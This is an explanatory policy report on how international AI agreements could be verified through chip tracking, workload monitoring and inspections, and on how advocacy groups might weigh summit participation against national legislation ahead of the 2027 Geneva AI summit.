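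Without verification, a country that pauses AI development risks losing its lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal for a US–China treaty, estimates that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's job into checking whether a country's declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and checking whether it has undeclared uses, either in known data centres or in hidden ones.

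### Counting and locating chips

Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips have to be manufactured, shipped and powered. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

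Chips that companies have already sold are harder to follow. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has matched only 15% of them to a facility. Its survey covered only large sites, so a fuller search would find more.

A cheater would use chips that never enter the register, such as smuggled ones or ones stockpiled before the agreement. Satellites can help find them, because a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test, software that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A cluster of 100 chips fits in an ordinary-looking 12-metre container.

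Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips could remain unaccounted for, and conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail.

Governments have a reason to build chip tracking even without a treaty, because the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspection of data centres as relatively established and suggests using export enforcement to test methods for later AI agreements.

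### How many chips would an inspector have to check?

With a register, inspectors can check a random sample of chips. Suppose 1% of the registered chips are running a forbidden job, such as part of a secret training run, and an inspector checks 300 at random. Each chip checked has a 99% chance of being compliant, so the chance that all 300 are compliant is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one forbidden job.

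The number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a chip that breaks the rules is roughly three divided by the share of such chips. The size of the register hardly matters in itself. A frontier training run may need 10,000 chips or more, and a violation of that size becomes harder to find as the number of legitimate chips grows, because it makes up a smaller share of the total.

| Registered chips | Chips on the forbidden job | Share | Random checks for a 95% chance |
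|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 20 million | 10,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 |

Several thousand checks are still manageable for an inspectorate with remote access to the chips. But the calculation makes strong assumptions:

- The register is complete. A hidden chip has no chance of selection, however large the sample.
- The operator cannot influence the selection or clear a chip before the inspector looks at it.
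- Every check recognises a forbidden job. If a check works only half the time, the 95% falls to 78%.
- Innocent chips never raise an alarm. If a test misread 3% of them, the inspector would have about nine false alarms to resolve in a sample of 300.

Most of the other methods exist to make these assumptions hold.

### Monitoring data centres

An inspector inside a known data centre wants to learn what kind of work the chips are doing, ideally without seeing the operator's models or data. The chips' electricity use reveals some of this. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 AI models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97% accuracy.

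Operators could disguise the signal. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that many such tests looked easy to fool, for instance by running training 20% more slowly so that it resembles inference. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises and trained their detector to resist evasion. It still caught at least 99% of training under three of them, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. This is encouraging, but the fourth disguise worked better, and results from one chip in a laboratory may not hold for a building with 100,000.

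Power readings also can't prove that declared work took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers an operator who controls the workload, clock speeds and idle states. The meter shows how much electricity the chips used, but the inspector needs separate evidence that the declared job used it.

Network traffic could supply some of that evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records the time and a short digital fingerprint of all traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world. The operator must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic, but the inspector never needs to keep the contents.

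A cruder option is to restrict the connection itself. If a group of chips can exchange only a little data with the outside, it can still be used to answer users' questions but not to take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most effective mechanisms if governments need verification soon, because existing technology is enough. Better methods for training one model across many sites would make this restriction less effective.

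Governments could also send inspectors now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates site visits as currently deployable, though they take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits.

### Checking declared computations

An inspector can check whether a declared computation is genuine by repeating parts of it. The operator logs the inputs and outputs, and the inspector reruns some entries on trusted machines. A different result suggests that the operator used another model or invented the entry.

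For years, checking AI computations by rerunning them was difficult because AI chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation. A cheater could blame a mismatch on this noise or hide a message in it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that the differences are predictable. It reproduced a language model's exact outputs across four types of Nvidia chip using a few known settings, chiefly the number of requests the chip had processed together. Recording that number adds almost no overhead for the operator.

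Cryptography could in principle let an operator prove its result without revealing the input, but the proofs are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove a single inference for a model of up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Repeating the work on trusted machines is more practical for now, but those machines need access to the operator's secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, inspected by both sides, that can run these checks privately.

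Rerunning the jobs an operator declares can't reveal jobs left out of its log. An inspector therefore also needs power and network traffic measurements to check whether the logged jobs account for all the chips' time.

### Secure hardware features

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching to each AI chip a secure processor that issues "receipts" of what data the chip processed and how. The receipts would show how an operator trained a model, so inspectors would not have to trust the operator's records.

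But the inspector would have to trust the hardware, which is hard when a rival's company could have built in a backdoor, or when an operator with physical control of it for years could open the case. Baker and colleagues list severe security problems of this kind and note that governments may have to replace insecure chips. They consider external devices easier to adopt, because engineers could fit them to chips already in use. Features built into the chips are the furthest from deployment, although some simpler versions are already common because they help protect against hackers.

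### Human sources

Large AI projects employ many people, some of whom may disclose violations. Whistleblower programmes, confidential interviews and intelligence agencies could reveal both hidden data centres and false declarations. Few technical methods can detect both. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the verification layer closest to ready, because they need no new technology.

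A cheater would keep the project small, staff it with loyal people and punish anyone who spoke. Nobody knows how often that would succeed. However, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that few researchers can advance the frontier, so rivals might notice if several disappeared into a secret programme. Rivals would lose some of this advantage if AI systems took over the research.

Interviews may matter even more for rules about research than for rules about chips, because inspectors cannot detect an idea by measuring power use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a halt to more capable AI would have to restrict certain research as well as chips, because better algorithms also drive progress.

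### How close is any of this to use?

Harack and colleagues assessed which agreements governments could verify in July 2025, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips or knowledge of risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
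| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Regulating computing in data centres matters most for frontier AI. Five years from that report would be mid-2030, but serious effort did not begin at once, as that date assumes. Baker and colleagues give no date, but they expect that cheaters will be able to get around the chip-based and external devices until engineers make substantial progress.

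In the meantime, governments could verify a cruder deal in which they switch data centres off, let inspectors confirm that they stay off, and use satellites to look for others. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, makes this point in the LessWrong post *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026). He argues that better tools would make the data centres useful again during a pause, so a treaty would require less sacrifice and be more likely.

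Companies have begun to build prototypes. Amodo, an engineering firm in Sheffield, is building a system that taps network traffic and reruns declared computations on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs a testbed on H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to break the defences and publishes both failures and successes. Both descriptions come from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, so they are the builders' own account.

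Verification research is a tiny field. Tom Milton, the head of Amodo, estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026) that the world had spent less than £15 million, and perhaps as little as £5 million, on technical verification research for international agreements. He counted about 15 full-time engineers and fewer than a dozen projects. Milton acknowledges that his company would gain from more funding, and no independent count is available, but Perrigo's TIME article *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) also refers to "a small group of engineers".

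If Milton is roughly right, a funder who paid for three more engineers would enlarge the workforce by a fifth. The same money would add very little to the existing effort around a summit or a bill in Congress. This is the strongest reason to think that money achieves more in verification research. It applies mainly to money rather than to people's time, because a campaigner who is good at persuading ministers can't design a tamper-proof enclosure.

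Such a campaigner could still persuade a government to support people who can do the research. Milton wants Britain's AI Security Institute to review existing prototypes, start its own verification team and give early grants. The review would need no new outside funding. The institute already has access to frontier models and government cybersecurity experts, which a charity would struggle to match.

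### Would governments use the tools?

A verification method can't bring about an agreement that governments don't want. In 1996, countries signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, and the treaty's organisation built a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring facilities. The network detects tests well, but the treaty has never taken legal effect because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

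Another nuclear agreement supports the case for verification research. Washington and Moscow signed a limit on the size of underground tests in 1974, but doubts about verifying compliance helped delay American ratification until 1990. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country's scientists measured an explosion at the other's test site. The two governments then agreed on stricter checks and brought the treaty into force. Warmer relations also helped, but without the science the governments would have had less to agree on.

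Advocates can't know in advance which of these cases AI will resemble, but they can compare the consequences of being wrong. If verification tools were developed and never used, perhaps tens of millions of pounds would be wasted. If rivals suddenly wanted a deal after a disaster and had no tools, they would have to choose between shutting down data centres and trusting each other, and it could take years to develop anything better.

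### Would inspections expose secrets?

Governments that want an agreement may still refuse inspectors, because data centres hold model weights, customers' data and sometimes military work, and any inspector could be a spy. Barnett expects that states may keep AI chips in sensitive military sites out of any tracking scheme, which would leave a gap where rivals are most suspicious. Harack and colleagues call this trade-off between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements.

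Technical methods can reduce the problem. Traffic fingerprints, private computation and power meters are all meant to confirm one narrow fact without revealing the rest. According to Milton, Britain ran mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to see whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. He proposes similar trials in data centres.

Verification tools could also give their owners too much power. A device that monitors every large data centre might help a government steal technology or switch off a rival's computers. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting checks to very large uses of computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A group that funds this research should pay for those protections too, since governments may copy the surveillance without the limits.

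### Would a verified deal last?

Most of these methods work because dangerous models need enormous amounts of computing. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability each year, by a factor of between 3 and 60 according to estimates Barnett cites. If a model needs 100,000 chips to train today, the same ability would need only 10,000 after roughly two years at the slower rate, or about seven months at the faster one. A site with 10,000 chips is about the smallest that satellites reliably recognise.

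Governments would then have to monitor smaller and smaller sites or restrict the research that makes training cheaper. Harack and colleagues assumed rapid algorithmic progress when they concluded that data centre rules could be verified, but their plan depends on checking small data centres as well as large ones.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models a related limit. Two countries pause development, but their stock of chips keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that breaks it could overtake the other. The other country would have less time to respond, so deterring cheating requires more monitoring. In the model, the deal holds as long as that monitoring costs no more than either country gains from the pause.

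In his main example, the deal can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost makes it unworkable from the start. He took his figures from a scenario, so the exact months mean little, but the comparison shows that research which only makes inspections cheaper could add more than a year to an agreement. His model counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets lost to it, so real governments might abandon a deal sooner.

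### Could research become a reason to wait?

A government that dislikes limits could fund verification research and announce that rules must wait for the results. Research is cheap and sounds responsible, so it might reduce support for law, much as a weak pledge can.

The lack of verification technology is a weak excuse for delaying domestic rules. California can require a company to publish a safety framework without knowing what anyone in China is doing. The excuse is stronger for a pause, where the fear that a rival will cheat is real. Advocates can leave less room for this excuse by asking for verification research together with steps that need no new technology, such as a chip register, whistleblower protection and site visits.

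Waiting also risks harm that no later tool can undo. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, inspectors may never be able to confirm that every copy is gone, because even the largest open models fit in about one terabyte of storage.

### Do summits create the demand?

The recent demand for verification came mostly from AI companies and their staff, not from the summits. On 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the request. Fortune (2026) reported that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that can confirm a slowdown is happening.

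In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*, McKay (2026) reports that Amodei called for slower progress in September and asked companies to admit outside evaluators. Some demand for verification also came from the UN. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief on verification from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, and the leaders behind September's Call for Control wanted to explore an international institution that could enable verification.

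Companies have mixed motives for supporting verification, since a requirement for global verification can also delay their domestic obligations. But their interest makes it easier to test the tools in real data centres, which campaigners could not arrange alone.

The summits contributed indirectly to verification research. The Bletchley Park summit helped produce the British institute that Milton now wants to lead the work. Belfield's plan never reached its inspection stage, and governments have not made verification a main subject of any summit so far.

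Geneva could still be a good place to show that the methods work. Milton wants Britain to make verification a central topic there. Switzerland could go further and host a small version of the 1988 experiment. It would need one rack of chips, an operator who tries to hide a training run, and inspectors from countries that distrust each other.

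## How can an advocacy group weigh summit work against the alternatives?

An advocacy group can score each option by estimating how much one more staff-year would raise the chance of a binding rule, multiplying that by the rule's value, and subtracting any harm the group would do by making a weak policy look acceptable. The scores are rough, but to calculate them, staff have to write down guesses they would otherwise leave unspoken, such as how much access they would lose by criticising a summit's host.

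The estimate should count only the difference the extra person makes. If twenty groups already support a bill with a 60% chance of passing, another year of work may be better spent on a less likely bill that nobody has drafted yet.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a binding international rule on frontier AI is worth 1,000 units, and a national one is worth 500 because it reaches fewer developers.

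- A staff-year of summit work raises the chance of the international rule by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth 0.002 × 1,000 = 2.0.
- A staff-year on national law raises the chance of the national rule by 0.3 points, which is worth 0.003 × 500 = 1.5.
- Endorsing a weak declaration lowers the chance of the international rule by 0.1 points, which costs 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.0.

Engagement without endorsement therefore scores 2.0, national law 1.5, and engagement with endorsement 1.0. A group that accepts these estimates should send someone to the Geneva summit but not praise a weak text. If it expects to end up praising whatever the host produces, it should work on national law instead.

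At 0.2 percentage points per staff-year, bringing about one extra international rule takes 500 staff-years on average. The Future of Life Institute has a little over 35 full-time staff, so this would take all of them about 14 years. One extra national rule would take them nine or ten. A group that finds these totals absurdly high or low should change its estimates before going further.

Small changes in the estimates also change the order of the options:

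| Assumption | Engage without endorsing | Engage and endorse | National law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Refusing to endorse halves the group's access | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Endorsement costs only 0.05 points | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both of these changes | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The international rule is worth 700 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

If refusing to endorse halves a group's access, working on national law ranks first. If endorsing does only half the assumed harm, engaging and endorsing rises from last place to a tie with national law. If both are true, a group at the summit does better to endorse than to refuse.

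### Which estimates decide the result?

Summit work scores 2.0 and national law 1.5, so national law would come out ahead if summit work lost more than a quarter of its score. That could happen if the group lost access, or if summit work does less to bring about a binding rule than the group assumed. The United States signed the New Delhi declaration, but Brookings took this to mean that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance. A group that agrees might put the effect of a staff-year of summit work below 0.15 points, and national law would then score higher.

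The value of a national rule depends on the country. For a group in California, it may be close to that of an international rule, because so many frontier developers work or sell there. A Swiss group might value a Swiss rule at 50 units, which would lower its score for national work to 0.15, far below its score for summit work.

Endorsement is worthwhile if the access it adds outweighs the harm from legitimizing national AI races. The harm is harder to estimate, because the best evidence comes from experiments on climate policy. It could also extend to national law. If praise for a declaration lowered the chance of a national rule by 0.1 points, the score for engagement with endorsement would fall by another 0.5 units, to 0.5.

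Groups can score coalitions in the same way, giving them a value between those of the national and the international rule. Verification research needs an extra step, because the tools help only if rival governments want a deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they will, and a staff-year raises the chance that the tools are ready by one percentage point. The research adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points, to the chance of an international rule, for a score of 1.0. Because the field is so small, a skilled engineer could plausibly add several times as much.

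### How much could AI change before Geneva?

The New Delhi and Geneva summits are about 16 months apart. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated for the evaluator METR that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this length, the "time horizon", as the time a human expert needs for tasks that AI completes at a given success rate, commonly 50%.

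| Interval | Months | Doublings | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi to Geneva | 16 | 4.4 | 22-fold |
| Early December 2026 to Geneva | 6.5 | 1.8 | 3.5-fold |
| Geneva to a summit one year later | 12 | 3.3 | 10-fold |

These figures assume that the trend holds. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A change of up to 10% would put the increase between the two summits at roughly 16-fold to 31-fold. The time horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human task times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

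A 22-fold increase in task length doesn't mean a model is 22 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Benchmarks may also overstate what AI does at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated. But even if the doubling time were twice as long as METR's estimate, task length would grow nearly fivefold between the two summits.

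The faster AI progresses, the less a slow route to binding rules is worth. California's SB 53 became law 16 months after the Seoul summit. If a promise made in Geneva took as long to become binding, it would take effect in October 2028, after a further 22-fold increase on METR's trend. In the worked example, work on national law becomes more valuable than summit work if the international rule arrives later than the national one and loses more than a quarter of its value through the delay.

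AI models improve so quickly that a clause about a particular ability of today's models could be out of date before leaders sign it. Advocates would do better to ask for a duty that stays useful as models improve, such as reporting incidents or reviewing risk thresholds every six months.

### How advocates divide the work

No single group has to do everything, and advocates already specialise. Some work directly with the host. In October 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) described a closed-door dialogue it had organised in New Delhi with two think tanks, Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation. India's technology ministry designated it an official pre-summit event, and the government's principal scientific adviser attended. The early consultation for Geneva was open to more people and drew 55 written submissions, 52 of them substantive, according to Digital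 Watch.

Others meet around the official programme. About 250 people from governments, companies, civil society and universities attended AI Safety Connect on 18 February 2026, according to Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026). One of its workshops, on defining and governing unacceptable AI risks, built on an earlier appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to AI Safety Connect. At a later event, AI Safety Connect co-founder Cyrus Hodes welcomed frontier AI commitments that India's technology minister had announced hours before, but pressed for more, according to Asianet Newsable's *Industry leaders discuss AI safety responsibility in New Delhi event*.

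Campaigners for a moratorium address governments from outside. On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for an immediate global halt to the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Many of them work on digital rights, labour or environmental justice, so support extended well beyond AI safety groups.

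Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the statement. It asks governments to begin negotiating a binding agreement and investors to pause financing. The moratorium would last until governments and companies had met five conditions:

- Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, including their containment and shutdown mechanisms.
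- Companies disclose safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies have a legal duty to prevent human rights and environmental harm, with civil and criminal liability.
- Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including some forms of recursive self-improvement.
- Governments strictly control the use of AI in critical sectors.

Protesters put similar demands to the public and to legislators. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and Public Citizen among the partners for its 20 October protest. The protesters wanted Congress to regulate AI, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November, and hundreds marched in London on 5 December with Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug,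 according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026).

Company employees have a distinct role because they can describe the risks from inside. Their July letter asking the US government for help with pacing AI development had 1,386 signatures by November, according to *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026). Pielemeier compared it with three other recent open letters and found that few people had signed more than one. The organisers had worked independently at about the same time, which he considered a sign of poor coordination across the field. He heads the Global Network Initiative, which co-leads the project behind one of the letters, so he has an interest in more cooperation, but anyone can check the overlap by comparing the signature lists.

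Groups with different tactics can endorse the same text, as unions, Christian organisations, PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute did with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for licensing and helps fund AI Safety Connect, so one organisation can support work both inside and outside a summit.

### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

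Advocates sometimes defend this division of labour by arguing that radicals make moderates look reasonable, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. In a negative radical flank effect, the radicals discredit the whole movement.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about one activist group, whose tactics and aims the researchers varied. They then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it.

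In the climate experiment, the radical version of the first group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars, while the moderate version held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Average support for the second group was 73.15 after participants read about the radical tactics and 69.31 after they read about the moderate ones. In the animal rights experiment, which used a shorter scale, the averages were 5.25 and 5.01. Both differences are statistically significant but small, about a seventh of a standard deviation.

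In the climate experiment, making the first group's aims more radical did not significantly change support for the moderate group. Some participants read that the first group wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year, while others read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years.

An AI moratorium is a radical aim, but its campaigners have mostly used marches, walkouts and open letters, which the experiments treated as moderate tactics. On this evidence, a think tank at the summit shouldn't expect the call for a moratorium to make the think tank more popular. The campaign may still help in ways the experiments did not measure, such as getting legislators to discuss a halt at all.

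The results also don't justify violence or sabotage. These harm people, and radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them, from 3.94 to 2.99 in the animal rights experiment. The design may also have favoured a positive result, since participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other and could easily contrast them. Simpson and colleagues warn that the effect could weaken or reverse if opponents convince the public that the groups are closely linked. The participants were members of the public, and a summit host deciding whom to invite may react quite differently.

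### What to settle before June 2027

Before an invitation or a friendly official puts pressure on its judgement, a group can decide what a summit text must contain to earn its endorsement. Endorsement does most harm when a text reassures people without obliging anyone to act. A reasonable minimum is therefore that the text makes at least one promise about severe risk, with a deadline and a way for outsiders to check it, and does not present voluntary measures as sufficient.

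The Seoul ministers' statement would have passed because of its promise on risk thresholds. The Paris and New Delhi declarations would both have failed. Four clauses would be worth asking for in Geneva:

- Governments will publish thresholds for severe risk by a stated date.
- Independent evaluators will test frontier models before release, and a named body will publish what it can of the results.
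- A named body will report before the next summit on which governments and companies have kept their promises.
- Voluntary measures do not replace binding law.

Independent evaluation is probably the easiest clause to build support for, because all four letters that Pielemeier compared treat independent oversight as essential. The clause on binding law would make it harder for officials to use the declaration as an excuse for not legislating. It also suits the host's stated aims, since Swiss officials want the summit to highlight international law and fundamental rights, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026).

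If a text merely lacks these clauses, a group should stay silent or publish a critical analysis. It should reserve public refusal for a text that does active damage, for instance by asking governments to postpone binding rules, calling industry's own measures sufficient, or making national leadership in AI a goal without mentioning severe risk. It should also object publicly if the host presents it as a supporter without its consent.

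A group that endorses a summit can put its praise and main complaint in one sentence, which makes the praise harder to quote alone. Aguirre did roughly this in his statement on the UN meeting in September.

A group needs a set condition for leaving summit work, because there is always another summit to wait for. If the Geneva declaration contains no promise to act on severe risk by a set date, it will be the third in a row without one, which would be a good reason to stop trying to influence declarations. Under a stricter rule of two in a row, a group would have left after New Delhi, just before the Swiss consultation opened.

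A group could also leave earlier if the host ignores it. The dates below apply if governments follow the New Delhi timetable, in which the EU announced that it would join the talks about five weeks before the leaders met.

| Date | What the group decides |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Records its estimates, agrees on clauses with allied groups and sends the wording to the Swiss organisers |
| Mid-May | Moves its drafting staff to other work if no official has been willing to discuss the wording |
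| About 12 June | Chooses between endorsement, silence and refusal, once the text is nearly final |
| 21–22 June | Publishes its verdict and reasons on the day the declaration appears |
| July | Compares the access it expected with the access it got, and decides whether to prepare for 2028 |

An advocacy group that leaves the negotiations can still attend other events in Geneva. PAIRS, a symposium on public participation in AI, and the UN telecommunications agency's AI for Good summit will take place alongside the main event, according to the Social Science Research Council's event listing *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. Critics can also organise their own meeting, as opponents of the G7 did in Geneva in June 2026 with a counter-summit on AI and inequality (Swissinfo, *Geneva G7 counter-summit debates perils of AI*, 2026).

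### Would fixed conditions get a group excluded?

A host that knows a group may refuse in public can invite a more agreeable one. Groups with firm conditions would then lose their access, while the most easily pleased groups would stay and speak for the whole field. In the worked example, national law becomes the better choice once the group loses more than a quarter of its access.

A group can lower the risk by telling the host its conditions privately and publishing them after the summit. It would still need to record them with its board or a funder beforehand, so that someone could check whether it had quietly changed them. The conditions for earning praise also help the host, since officials can see from them how to win the group's support. If several respected groups adopt the same minimum, excluding all of them becomes more embarrassing for the host than negotiating with them.

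The Future of Life Institute is one encouraging case. It urged governments not to sign the Paris statement in 2025, and a year later AI Safety Connect listed it as a funder of AI Safety Connect's programme in New Delhi. But the programme was a side event, and funding it doesn't show that the Indian hosts would have given the institute a say in the declaration.

A small group that depends on invitations may reasonably decide that public conditions are too risky. It can still keep private ones and stay silent about a bad text, which reduces its access less than a refusal would and does less harm than praise.

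### Are the estimates too uncertain to use?

Nobody can measure a change of 0.2 percentage points in the chance of a treaty. Suppose each score in the example has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the true value, and the errors are independent. Summit work would then have only about a 62% chance of being better than national law, even though its score is a third higher.

The estimates are also easily biased. Staff who enjoy international meetings will tend to assume that the meetings matter, and lobbyists who have spent years on a bill will tend to assume the same of the bill. Two people with different backgrounds can make the estimates separately and compare them before the group sets its budget. If they rank the options differently, the group can investigate the estimates that caused the difference.

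Groups often find it easier to judge whether a value is above or below the point where their decision changes than to estimate it precisely. Staff may not know whether summit work adds 0.1 or 0.3 points, but they may know from experience whether criticising a host would lose them more than a quarter of their meetings. Some comparisons also have much wider gaps than 2.0 against 1.5. A small Swiss organisation and a team of lawyers in Sacramento can see without precise figures that they should probably spend the next year differently from each other.

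Uncertainty is less of an obstacle when a group is deciding whether to endorse a summit. Withholding praise takes no staff time, and the main downside is lost access, which the group can partly observe. If no official has ever made access depend on a friendly press release, the group probably loses little by refusing to write one.
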